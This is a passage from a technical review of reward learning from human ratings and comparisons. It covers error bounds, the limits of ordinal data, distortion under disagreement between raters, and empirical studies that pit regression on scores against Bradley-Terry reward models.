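Burchfiel and colleagues didn't analyse how the error falls with the number of scores, because they saw few plausible assumptions to make about where the trajectories come from. El Asri and colleagues do make such assumptions. They suppose that the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution, that the true reward is linear in the features, and that the noise averages to zero on every trajectory and rarely takes extreme values. With $d$ features, $n$ trajectories and noise of size $\sigma$, the mean squared error of the learned step reward is then at most

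$$\frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2\big(d + 2\sqrt{d \ln(9/q)} + 2\ln(9/q)\big)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-q$, apart from terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. For five features, $\sigma = 1$ and 95% confidence, the second fraction is about 0.026 at 1,000 trajectories. This is a squared error, so halving the typical error takes four times as many scores.

The first fraction describes how well conditioned the features are. The eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ measures how much information the scored trajectories give about the combination of weights they constrain least, and $\lambda_M$ measures how much the features of single states can magnify an error in the weights. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, $\lambda_m$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

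A wrong reward also leads to a wrong policy, and the error grows on the way. The bound on the squared loss in value is the bound on the reward error multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The denominator makes the bound grow with the horizon, because small errors at each step add up over a long run. At a discount factor of 0.9, it multiplies the bound by 100. Each $C$ measures mismatch, and is large if the policy often visits states that are rare in the distribution on which the reward error was averaged. It is never below 1, and El Asri and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate. Even with no mismatch and an eigenvalue ratio of 1, the five-feature example gives a typical loss of up to 3.2. For comparison, returns cannot exceed 10 if each step's reward is between 0 and 1.

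So the theorem is more useful for the rate at which its error bound shrinks than for the bound's numerical values. It also requires a minimum amount of data. With the 100 features in El Asri and colleagues' simulations, that minimum is 5,900 trajectories for 95% confidence, but the error was already falling between 100 and 1,000.

This bound vanishes with more data because zero-mean errors cancel. It fails if the errors don't have zero mean, and rounding can cause this. A perfectly consistent rater who rounds to whole numbers scores a return of 6.3 as 6 every time, so averaging repeated scores never recovers the missing 0.3. A little inconsistency can help, because if the rater's judgement varies with a standard deviation of 1 before rounding, the scores average almost exactly 6.3.

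### What a likelihood converges to

If a reward, combined with the assumed rater model, predicts the true distribution of responses, it has a higher log-likelihood on average than any reward that predicts a different distribution. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With enough responses, maximum likelihood therefore finds the true reward or another that predicts the same distribution of responses. If the rater model is wrong, maximum likelihood finds the reward whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, which may be a poor reward.

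How much of the model has to be right depends on the response. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the following conditions for least squares and the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\sum_i \big(v_i - \hat w \cdot \psi_i\big)\,\psi_i = 0, \qquad \sum_{i,j} \big(y_{ij} - \sigma(\hat w \cdot \Delta_{ij})\big)\,\Delta_{ij} = 0.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ wins and 0 otherwise, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in feature totals, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function. Both fits match feature-weighted averages of the responses, so least squares does not require the noise to have a particular shape. In a choice between two options, the probability that one wins determines the whole distribution, so the Bradley-Terry model has to get that distribution right.

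When raters disagree, a probabilistic model usually can't recover the intended objective. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every answer to a prompt can have its own reward, the fitted model ranks the answers by their average win rate against the other candidates, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and always beats Z, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer X to Y. If nobody had compared Z with anything, X would have come first. The learned reward therefore depends on which candidates were in the data.

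A missing feature can cause a worse error. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a linear reward can reverse a preference that every rater shares. The theorem covers a wide class of losses on comparisons, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the only feature is an answer's length, and every rater ranks a 400-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer with a factual error last. Two of the three comparisons favour the longer answer, so the model learns to reward length and ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one. Least squares makes the same mistake when the answers are scored 10, 5 and 2 in the raters' order.

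Small errors in the rater model can also have large effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that when rewards are inferred from behaviour, a small adversarial bias in the human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward. Something similar can happen with scores. Suppose a path with 100 road steps and 100 mud steps has a true return of −100, and adding one mud step lowers the return to −103. A rater who scores these paths −102 and −101 is wrong by about 2% on each. The fitted weights are −2.02 for road and +1 for mud, so both have the wrong sign. Better coverage would prevent this. The paper also identifies reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model.

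*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the effects of irrational behaviour with those of misunderstanding it. In simulated decision problems and a driving task, wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational did far more harm than varying the kind of irrationality while modelling it correctly. A bias can be fairly harmless if the algorithm accounts for it. For example, when a person is modelled as looking only a few steps ahead, the algorithm won't treat a short-sighted choice as indifference to later outcomes.

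### What each kind of response can identify

Skalse and colleagues determine which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of rater response, given unlimited data and a correct model of the rater. Their theorems allow each transition to have any reward, so they don't use the constraint that a few shared features would provide.

| Response | What it leaves undetermined | Grade of recovery |
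|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | shifts of reward along a path that leave every return unchanged; unreachable steps | up to harmless changes |
| Bradley-Terry frequencies, complete trajectories | the same, plus a constant added to every return | up to harmless changes |
| Bradley-Terry frequencies, fragments of any length | only impossible steps | exact reward |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | as for frequencies of complete trajectories, plus the scale | up to harmless changes |
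| Noiseless order of complete trajectories | at least as much as choices between gambles | same ordering |

Fragments reveal the most because they can be as short as a single step, or empty. If the rater prefers one road step to nothing 88% of the time, the log odds give its value of 2 directly. The rater would prefer a mud step to nothing only 5% of the time, which gives −3. This assumes that the size of the rater's noise is known, and comparing a step with nothing would be a strange task for any rater.

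Choices between gambles reveal relative distances, as noisy comparisons do, but the inference doesn't depend on the form of the noise. A rater's preference for the coin-toss track over path Q gives information about these distances that no ranking of the five paths contains.

If scores equal the return on average, unlimited data reveal the exact returns, as in the first row. If the scores have an unknown offset, they belong in the second row. Rating categories reveal as much as gambles do if the noise has a known shape, but at most the order of the returns if there is no noise.

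### Two policies that trade places

The limits of ordinal data matter for language models too. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm using only data on which answer is better can always pick the best available policy.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt may not determine which policy a developer prefers overall. Suppose two policies differ on only two prompts. The first policy gives the better answer to a question about a medicine, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a birthday greeting. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical answer and prefers the first policy, while the other cares more about the greeting and prefers the second. Their datasets only compare answers to the same prompt, so they are identical, and any algorithm must choose the same policy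 for both developers and be wrong for one of them.

This is the coin-toss problem in another form, since chance decides which prompt arrives. The problem disappears if a policy can give the best answer to every prompt, because then there is nothing to trade off. Whitfill and Slocum give some evidence that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

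Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't recover the strength of a preference from its frequency, because frequency measures how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone would reject both an answer with a glaring spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice, although the medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so the frequency for a given pair can't be measured directly. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the model must be wrong because the strengths people report don't follow a logistic distribution, but this is less convincing. The model assumes logistic errors in judging a given pair, and makes no assumption about how strengths vary across pairs.

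Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one answer with the other. They then fit the reward by difference regression, using these prices in place of score differences. They prove that with enough data this always leads to the best available policy, provided the prices equal the true differences in value and cover every prompt and pair of answers.

To test this, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of policies that differed on just three prompts, so that raters could also say which policy they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on prices favoured the preferred policy 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on prices was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These numbers overlap because either choice counted as right when the rater had no preference. The raters had already priced the three changes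 when they chose between the policies, so some may have just added up their own prices. The result still shows that prices weren't too noisy to be useful, and raters said that giving them took only 6–10% longer than choosing.

### How much welfare order-only data can lose

Failing to find the best policy every time may be tolerable if the loss is small. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and users choose according to their own Bradley-Terry models, with a parameter $\beta$ that is higher for more consistent choices. For a single user who repeats each comparison many times, the distortion is 1, meaning that nothing is lost. With many different users who each make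 one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a single Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so each answer wins about 50% of its comparisons. No method can identify the special answer from these comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08.

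Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other available policy beats in more than half of head-to-head comparisons. The proof bounds the logistic curve with straight lines. If $W$ is average utility, $L = 1/4$ is the curve's slope at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$, then the chance that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ is at most $\tfrac12 + \beta\,(L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi'))$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, so $L\,W(\text{Nash}) \ge \ell\,W(\text{best})$. The distortion is therefore at most $L/\ell$, which equals the lower limit.

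The upper bound for a single Bradley-Terry reward holds only if training can move the policy freely. Developers usually keep the new policy close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of the usual method can grow exponentially with $\beta$ under this constraint, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

These bounds also apply to a choice between whole policies, if each random pairing of a user with a prompt counts as a voter. This only partly answers Whitfill and Slocum. In one of their examples, fixing a medical error is worth 100 and each of two improvements in style is worth 0.2, or 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If raters prefer the better style 99% of the time, $\beta$ must be about 2,300, and the guarantee allows a loss by a factor of about 1,150. At $\beta = 5$ the guarantee is useful, but raters would then prefer the better style only 50.2% of the time.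 The reply therefore works only if people are unsure about differences that hardly matter, but people are sure about spelling mistakes.

Treating groups separately can reduce the loss that comes from disagreement between users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that can respond differently to different groups, even when the groups overlap. The policy matches the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite answer. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Asking each person more than one question also helps. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons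 per rater are enough to identify the distribution of rater types.

### A bias that the data cannot reveal

All these results assume that the form of the rater's responses is known. An algorithm that had to learn both the reward and the rater's biases from the same data would face a more basic problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so even knowing what a person does in every situation does not rule out any reward.

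Their proof concerns actions, but it also applies to scores if the rater's scoring rule takes the place of the planner. The scores 6, −1 and −2 fit a rater who values road at 2 and mud at −3 and reports returns honestly. A rater who values road at −2 and mud at 3 but reverses the sign of every score would give the same scores to these and any other paths, so scoring more paths could never distinguish the two.

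Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, and some absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify many particular human biases.

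Raters with less extreme biases than sign reversal are a real problem. The worst-step rater gives A, B and C scores of 2, −3 and −3. An honest rater would give the same scores if the robot earned 2 for setting out on a path, lost 5 once if it touched mud, however much mud it touched, and nothing else mattered. Under the first explanation, every further mud step lowers the reward for a robot already in mud, while under the second it has no effect. We can't tell from these three scores whether the rater has a bias or the model lacks a feature.

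Identifying the intended objective requires an assumption from outside the scores, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They point out that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Researchers could have raters score a task whose rewards are already known, as in the delivery game, and measure how the scores differ from the returns. They would still have to assume that raters' scores differ from the returns in the same way on the task of interest.

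### Which method copes with which fault

The table considers each fault separately. It assumes plenty of varied trajectories and, except where the fault is a missing feature, a linear reward that the features can express. The right-hand column also assumes that the shape of the noise matches the model's. Without noise, the cumulative and Bradley-Terry models can guarantee only an ordering. "None" means that the method guarantees no grade of recovery, although the resulting policy may still perform well.

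| Fault | Distance minimisation | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Least squares: none if lengths vary. With an intercept or score differences: exact reward | Cumulative model or Bradley-Terry: up to harmless changes |
| Uneven scale | Least squares: none. R4: same ordering, for trajectories in different categories | Cumulative model: up to harmless changes |
| Heavy noise that averages to zero | Least squares: exact reward, but only with many scores | Gaussian likelihood: exact reward. Cumulative model or Bradley-Terry: up to harmless changes |
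| Cut-off scores | Least squares: none | Censored regression: exact reward. Cumulative model: up to harmless changes |
| Missing feature | None. If the feature is the same for all answers to a prompt, difference regression: up to harmless changes | None. If the feature is the same for all answers to a prompt, Bradley-Terry: up to harmless changes |
| Consistently biased rater | None, unless outside information identifies the bias and the user can correct the scores | None, unless outside information identifies the bias and the model includes it |

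## Measured comparisons of the two approaches

A method with weaker guarantees can still do better when labels are limited, so the choice between the two families also depends on experimental results. Several studies have used both regression on scores and the Bradley-Terry model to fit rewards for the same task. Their results differ on which works better, largely because they held different factors constant.

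### Exact totals against exact comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on people's choices between clips of one to two seconds, collected while the agent was still learning. In one test, they replaced the human with a program that had access to the true reward. The regression network minimised the squared error against each clip's exact total reward, while the Bradley-Terry model was trained only on which of two clips had the higher total. Each version received 700 labels on simulated robots and about 5,500 on Atari video games.

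On the robots, learning from comparisons worked much better. On Atari the two versions often performed very differently, but neither was consistently ahead.

The program never made a mistake, so rater error can't explain the gap on the robots. On paper, regression even had the advantage. Its scores were exact returns, while the Bradley-Terry model wrongly assumed an inconsistent rater. Exact totals also contain more information, since 700 of them determine the order of all 244,650 pairs of clips. (A comparison involves two clips and a total only one, so the comparison version may have drawn on twice as many clips, but that seems a small advantage next to the information it gave up.)

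Christiano and colleagues attributed the result to the scale of the rewards, which varied a lot on the robots. Suppose two clips from early in training have totals of 1 and 2, and a later clip has a total of 200. Predicting 2 and 1 for the early clips reverses their order but adds only 2 to the squared error, while predicting 195 for the later clip adds 25. Training therefore concentrates on the large totals, although an agent that can barely walk needs the small distinctions. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, reversing the early pair in this way adds 1.31 to the loss, and predicting a gap of 194 instead of 199 between the later clip and an early one adds almost nothing.

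On Atari, Christiano and colleagues clipped the rewards, so the network effectively had to predict only their sign. This removed the problem of scale, and comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage. They couldn't clip rewards on the robot tasks, where the relative size of rewards matters. The advantage of comparisons on those tasks is therefore more an argument against squared error on raw totals than against scores, since the same totals could have been converted into the pairwise labels that did better.

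The test also leaves out Christiano and colleagues' main reason for collecting comparisons, which was that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. Comparisons also have a known weakness that the test avoids. They leave a constant in the reward undetermined, which can do harm when episodes vary in length. Christiano and colleagues removed this variation, for instance by replacing the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls with a penalty for falling.

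### Ratings and comparisons from one simulated rater

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader test with six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments: six robots learning to move, one robot arm and three driving tasks. They cut 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from the training runs of expert agents. For ratings, they divided the range of returns into ten equal-width bins and fitted the scores of 1 to 10 by squared error. For comparisons, they ranked the two clips in each pair by return, left out pairs with very similar returns, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model. The other four kinds were demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave the average reward of a group of similar states and actions.

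No kind of feedback was best in every environment, and other kinds matched or beat comparisons across them. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best. This isn't surprising, because a description assigns a reward directly to a kind of step, so the algorithm doesn't have to divide a total among 50 steps. Metz and colleagues concede that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

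They then added noise, and ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. The effect on the trained agents was less predictable, and moderate noise sometimes improved them. In general, correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agents performed. On a four-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true one but the agents fell well short of expert level, while on a humanoid some agents came close to that level with much lower correlations.

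Two features of the noise limit what the test can show about human raters. Metz and colleagues generated comparisons by adding noise to the returns and then ranking them, so a comparison had the same errors as a pair of scores. Shah and colleagues found that people make fewer errors when they compare directly, and the simulation leaves out that advantage. For ratings, the noise followed a bell curve cut off at 1 and 10. At a noise setting of 0.5, which gives the curve a standard deviation of 5 points before the cut, a clip whose correct rating is 10 would get about 6.6 on average, and one whose correct rating is 1 would get about 4.4. The averages in between lie almost on a straight line, so this noise compresses the scale evenly, which least squares handles well. The simulated rater also never drifted or used the scale unevenly.

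Some implementation choices may also have favoured one approach. The regression had no intercept, so ratings of 1 to 10 make the average step reward positive. Where an episode ends when the robot falls, this acts as a bonus for staying upright, at least for agents trained on unnormalised rewards, and may have favoured ratings. The main experiments also averaged the predictions of several partly overlapping networks, which may have favoured comparisons. In an earlier trial with single-step feedback on a running robot, averaging over several networks had brought comparisons up to the level of the true reward but made ratings worse.

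Squared error on the category numbers may not be the strongest method that uses ratings. In 2026, Kharyal and colleagues' ranking method, R4, outperformed comparison-based methods on several simulated control tasks.

### The same answers, rated and compared by people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) aimed to compare the two approaches for language models on matched data. The existing HelpSteer2 collection had ratings from 0 to 4 for two answers to each prompt, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues released preferences between the same answers. After rating both answers, three to five annotators per prompt had chosen the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call a tie.

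The regression model predicts the ratings by squared error. Wang and colleagues compared it with three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The plain version ignores the strength of the preference. The second uses the strength $m$ (1, 2 or 3) as a margin, as in Llama 2. The third, which they introduced, multiplies the loss by the strength:

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A strong preference then counts as three ordinary ones, but the gap in reward doesn't have to reach any particular size. Suppose annotators called an answer much better and the model puts it ahead by 1. The margin loss is 2.13, although the model has the order right, while the scaled loss is 0.94.

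All the models started from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. The scores are average accuracies over the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
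| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart, which Wang and colleagues treat as a draw. Training first on ratings and then on preferences gave a score of 93.7. Pushing the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them raised the score to 94.1. The reverse order didn't help, as regression that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model reached only 92.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Bradley-Terry rewards, which ranged from about −35 to 5, were a bad starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

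To test whether the gain came from the second loss or the new labels, Wang and colleagues converted the old ratings into pairs and used these in the second stage in place of the real preferences. The score was 92.9, no better than the 93.0 of regression alone. Changing the loss without adding new information therefore gave no improvement, while the real preferences added 0.7 points. These preferences contain information that the ratings lack. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and converting ratings into pairs loses these cases.

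The 0.3-point gap between the best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch calls for caution. Wang and colleagues later removed 42 of about 10,000 prompts because they shared a run of words with prompts in RewardBench, and after retraining the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. That 0.4-point drop is larger than the gap, whether it came from removing the overlap or from ordinary variation between training runs. They also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each model to report and how to weight the five attributes.

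### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two sets of labels to train reward models from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained the regression models to predict all five attributes and the Bradley-Terry models with the plain loss. For both methods, they tried ten learning rates on every language model.

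This time regression did better on 37 of the 40 models, with an average RewardBench score of 75.6 against 62.6 for Bradley-Terry. Guessing would score 50. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss. They conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the underlying model and is the better choice where ratings are available.

Many of the Bradley-Terry scores look like the result of failed training rather than a slightly worse reward. The Chat category is so easy that even the weakest regression model scored 84.6% on it. Falcon3-10B, the largest model in the study, scored 95.5% on Chat with regression but 53.1% with Bradley-Terry. Yet Wang and colleagues' plain Bradley-Terry model, trained from scratch on the same preferences, had reached 97.5%.

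### Why the two studies disagree

Ahrabian and colleagues point to model size. They observe that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, and suggest that it might close at 70 billion parameters. Their own results don't support this trend. Averaging the differences in their tables gives:

| Parameters | Number of models | Average lead of regression |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 5.2 points |
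| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 16.9 points |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 16.3 points |

The largest model also has the largest gap, at 28.2 points. A model with 70 billion parameters may still behave in a qualitatively different way, but extrapolating from these 40 models would not lead us to expect the two approaches to perform equally well.

The amount of training seems a better explanation. Both studies used two training passes over the ratings and one over the preferences, because Wang and colleagues had found that a second pass over the preferences led to overfitting. There are also fewer preferences. With batches of 64, one pass over the 6,766 training pairs allows about 106 updates, whereas two passes over some 20,000 rated answers allow about 600. A reward model starts with an untrained output layer, and a hundred small updates may be enough for some language models but not others. This would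 fit Wang and colleagues' finding that every Bradley-Terry version improved when it started from a trained regression model. The amount of training doesn't fully explain the overfitting that Ahrabian and colleagues saw, and nobody has tested this explanation by giving both losses the same number of updates.

How the researchers chose the final model matters more when training is unstable. Wang and colleagues tested four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench and reported the best, which can give an erratic run a good score. Ahrabian and colleagues selected Bradley-Terry models by their accuracy on held-out preferences, a stricter procedure that gives less protection against a bad run.

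**Dropped pairs.** The preference data leave out the 22% of pairs on which the annotators' average was zero, and another 10% on which they disagreed too widely. Both studies trained on the remaining pairs, so the filter can't explain why the studies disagree, but it makes each comparison uneven because regression kept the ratings for the answers in the dropped pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues say that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent ties, which is true of the plain loss, but Christiano and colleagues handled ties by counting each one as half a win for each clip. The filter probably helped overall. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with wide disagreement, the score of their combined model fell by one point, from 93.7 to 92.7. That drop is about three times the 0.3-point gap between the best models of each family when trained from scratch.

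Regression could also use ratings of five attributes per answer, while the Bradley-Terry model had one preference per pair. At 70 billion parameters, regression on helpfulness alone did better than regression on all five. The other four attributes may have helped smaller models, which Ahrabian and colleagues always trained on all five. They searched for the weights that best predicted held-out preferences and used them to combine the five predictions into one reward, so their regression models also learned a little from comparisons.

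Both studies used RewardBench, so the choice of benchmark can't explain their disagreement either. Its labels seem sound: when Ahrabian and colleagues had people re-judge 50 of the tasks that their best models most often got wrong, the majority agreed with the official answer in 98% of cases. But RewardBench only tests whether a reward puts two answers to the same prompt in the right order, so a reward can score perfectly even if the distances between its values are badly distorted or it adds an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure what Wang and colleagues consider the main practical advantage of regression, a scale with fixed meaning. A predicted rating of 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so a developer can discard training data rated below a threshold. A score from their best Bradley-Terry model means little by itself, since an answer with a reward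 of −15 was as likely to be the better one as the worse one.

### Feedback, loss and cost

These tests mix up three questions: what to ask the rater, which loss to fit, and how much labelling a given budget buys.

| Test | Same labels? | Same loss? | Same amount of labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: totals or comparisons | no | no | same number of labels |
| Metz and colleagues: ratings or comparisons | no, but both come from the same returns | no | same pool of clips |
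| Wang and colleagues: regression or Bradley-Terry | no | no | no, fewer pairs survive the filter |
| Ahrabian and colleagues: regression or Bradley-Terry | no | no | no, fewer pairs survive the filter |
| Wang and colleagues: real preferences or converted ratings | no | yes | no, the preferences are extra |
| Lee and colleagues: scores or score differences | yes | no | yes |

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the loss, and their analysis of bias and variance explains when difference regression should help. In their language-model test, they generated 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. Both methods fitted a linear reward to the same internal representation of the same answers. With 512 scored answers for each training prompt, difference regression lost 9.7%, 13.0% or 24.0% less reward through bad choices than the other method,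 depending on the scoring model. In a further test on mathematics problems, a version that learned only from the order of the scores led to more correct final answers than regression did. The choice of loss can therefore matter even when the labels are identical. However, people will rarely score 512 answers to one prompt, and a reward model's scores don't have the inconsistencies of human scores.

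Besides the 92.9 and 93.7, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the labels alone by training a chat model with DPO, once on the real preferences and once on preferences converted from ratings. On two benchmarks judged by a GPT-4 model, the model trained on real preferences won 40.4% and 52.8% of its comparisons with a reference model, while the one trained on converted ratings won 32.6% and 47.7%. Asking people to compare answers clearly worked better here than deriving comparisons from their ratings. But before DPO the chat model had won 38.1% and 55.7%, so both kinds of training made it worse on the second benchmark. The annotators had also rated both answers just before stating a preference, and their preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. People who compare answers without rating them first might differ more from people who rate.

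None of the head-to-head tests gave the two methods equal rater time. White and colleagues measured labelling speeds on clips as short as those in the 2017 experiment. At those speeds, 700 comparisons take as long as about 1,130 good-or-bad ratings. Giving both methods the same number of labels therefore favours comparisons, at least for short clips. The time each label takes also depends on clip length. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and that with very short clips raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. They chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

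The number of labels needed also depends on their quality. On the simulated robots, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as perfect ones to equally useful, depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues didn't collect human scores, so there is no matching figure for regression.

When people rate language models' answers, reading them probably takes most of the time, so a rater who has already read two answers to rate them can add a preference with little extra effort. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators added one choice and a written justification of about 480 characters. The justifications were not needed for training. Models that learned to write one before choosing an answer scored at most 88.4 on RewardBench, while a model that learned to name the better answer directly scored 90.0. Writing the justifications may still have made the annotators choose more carefully.
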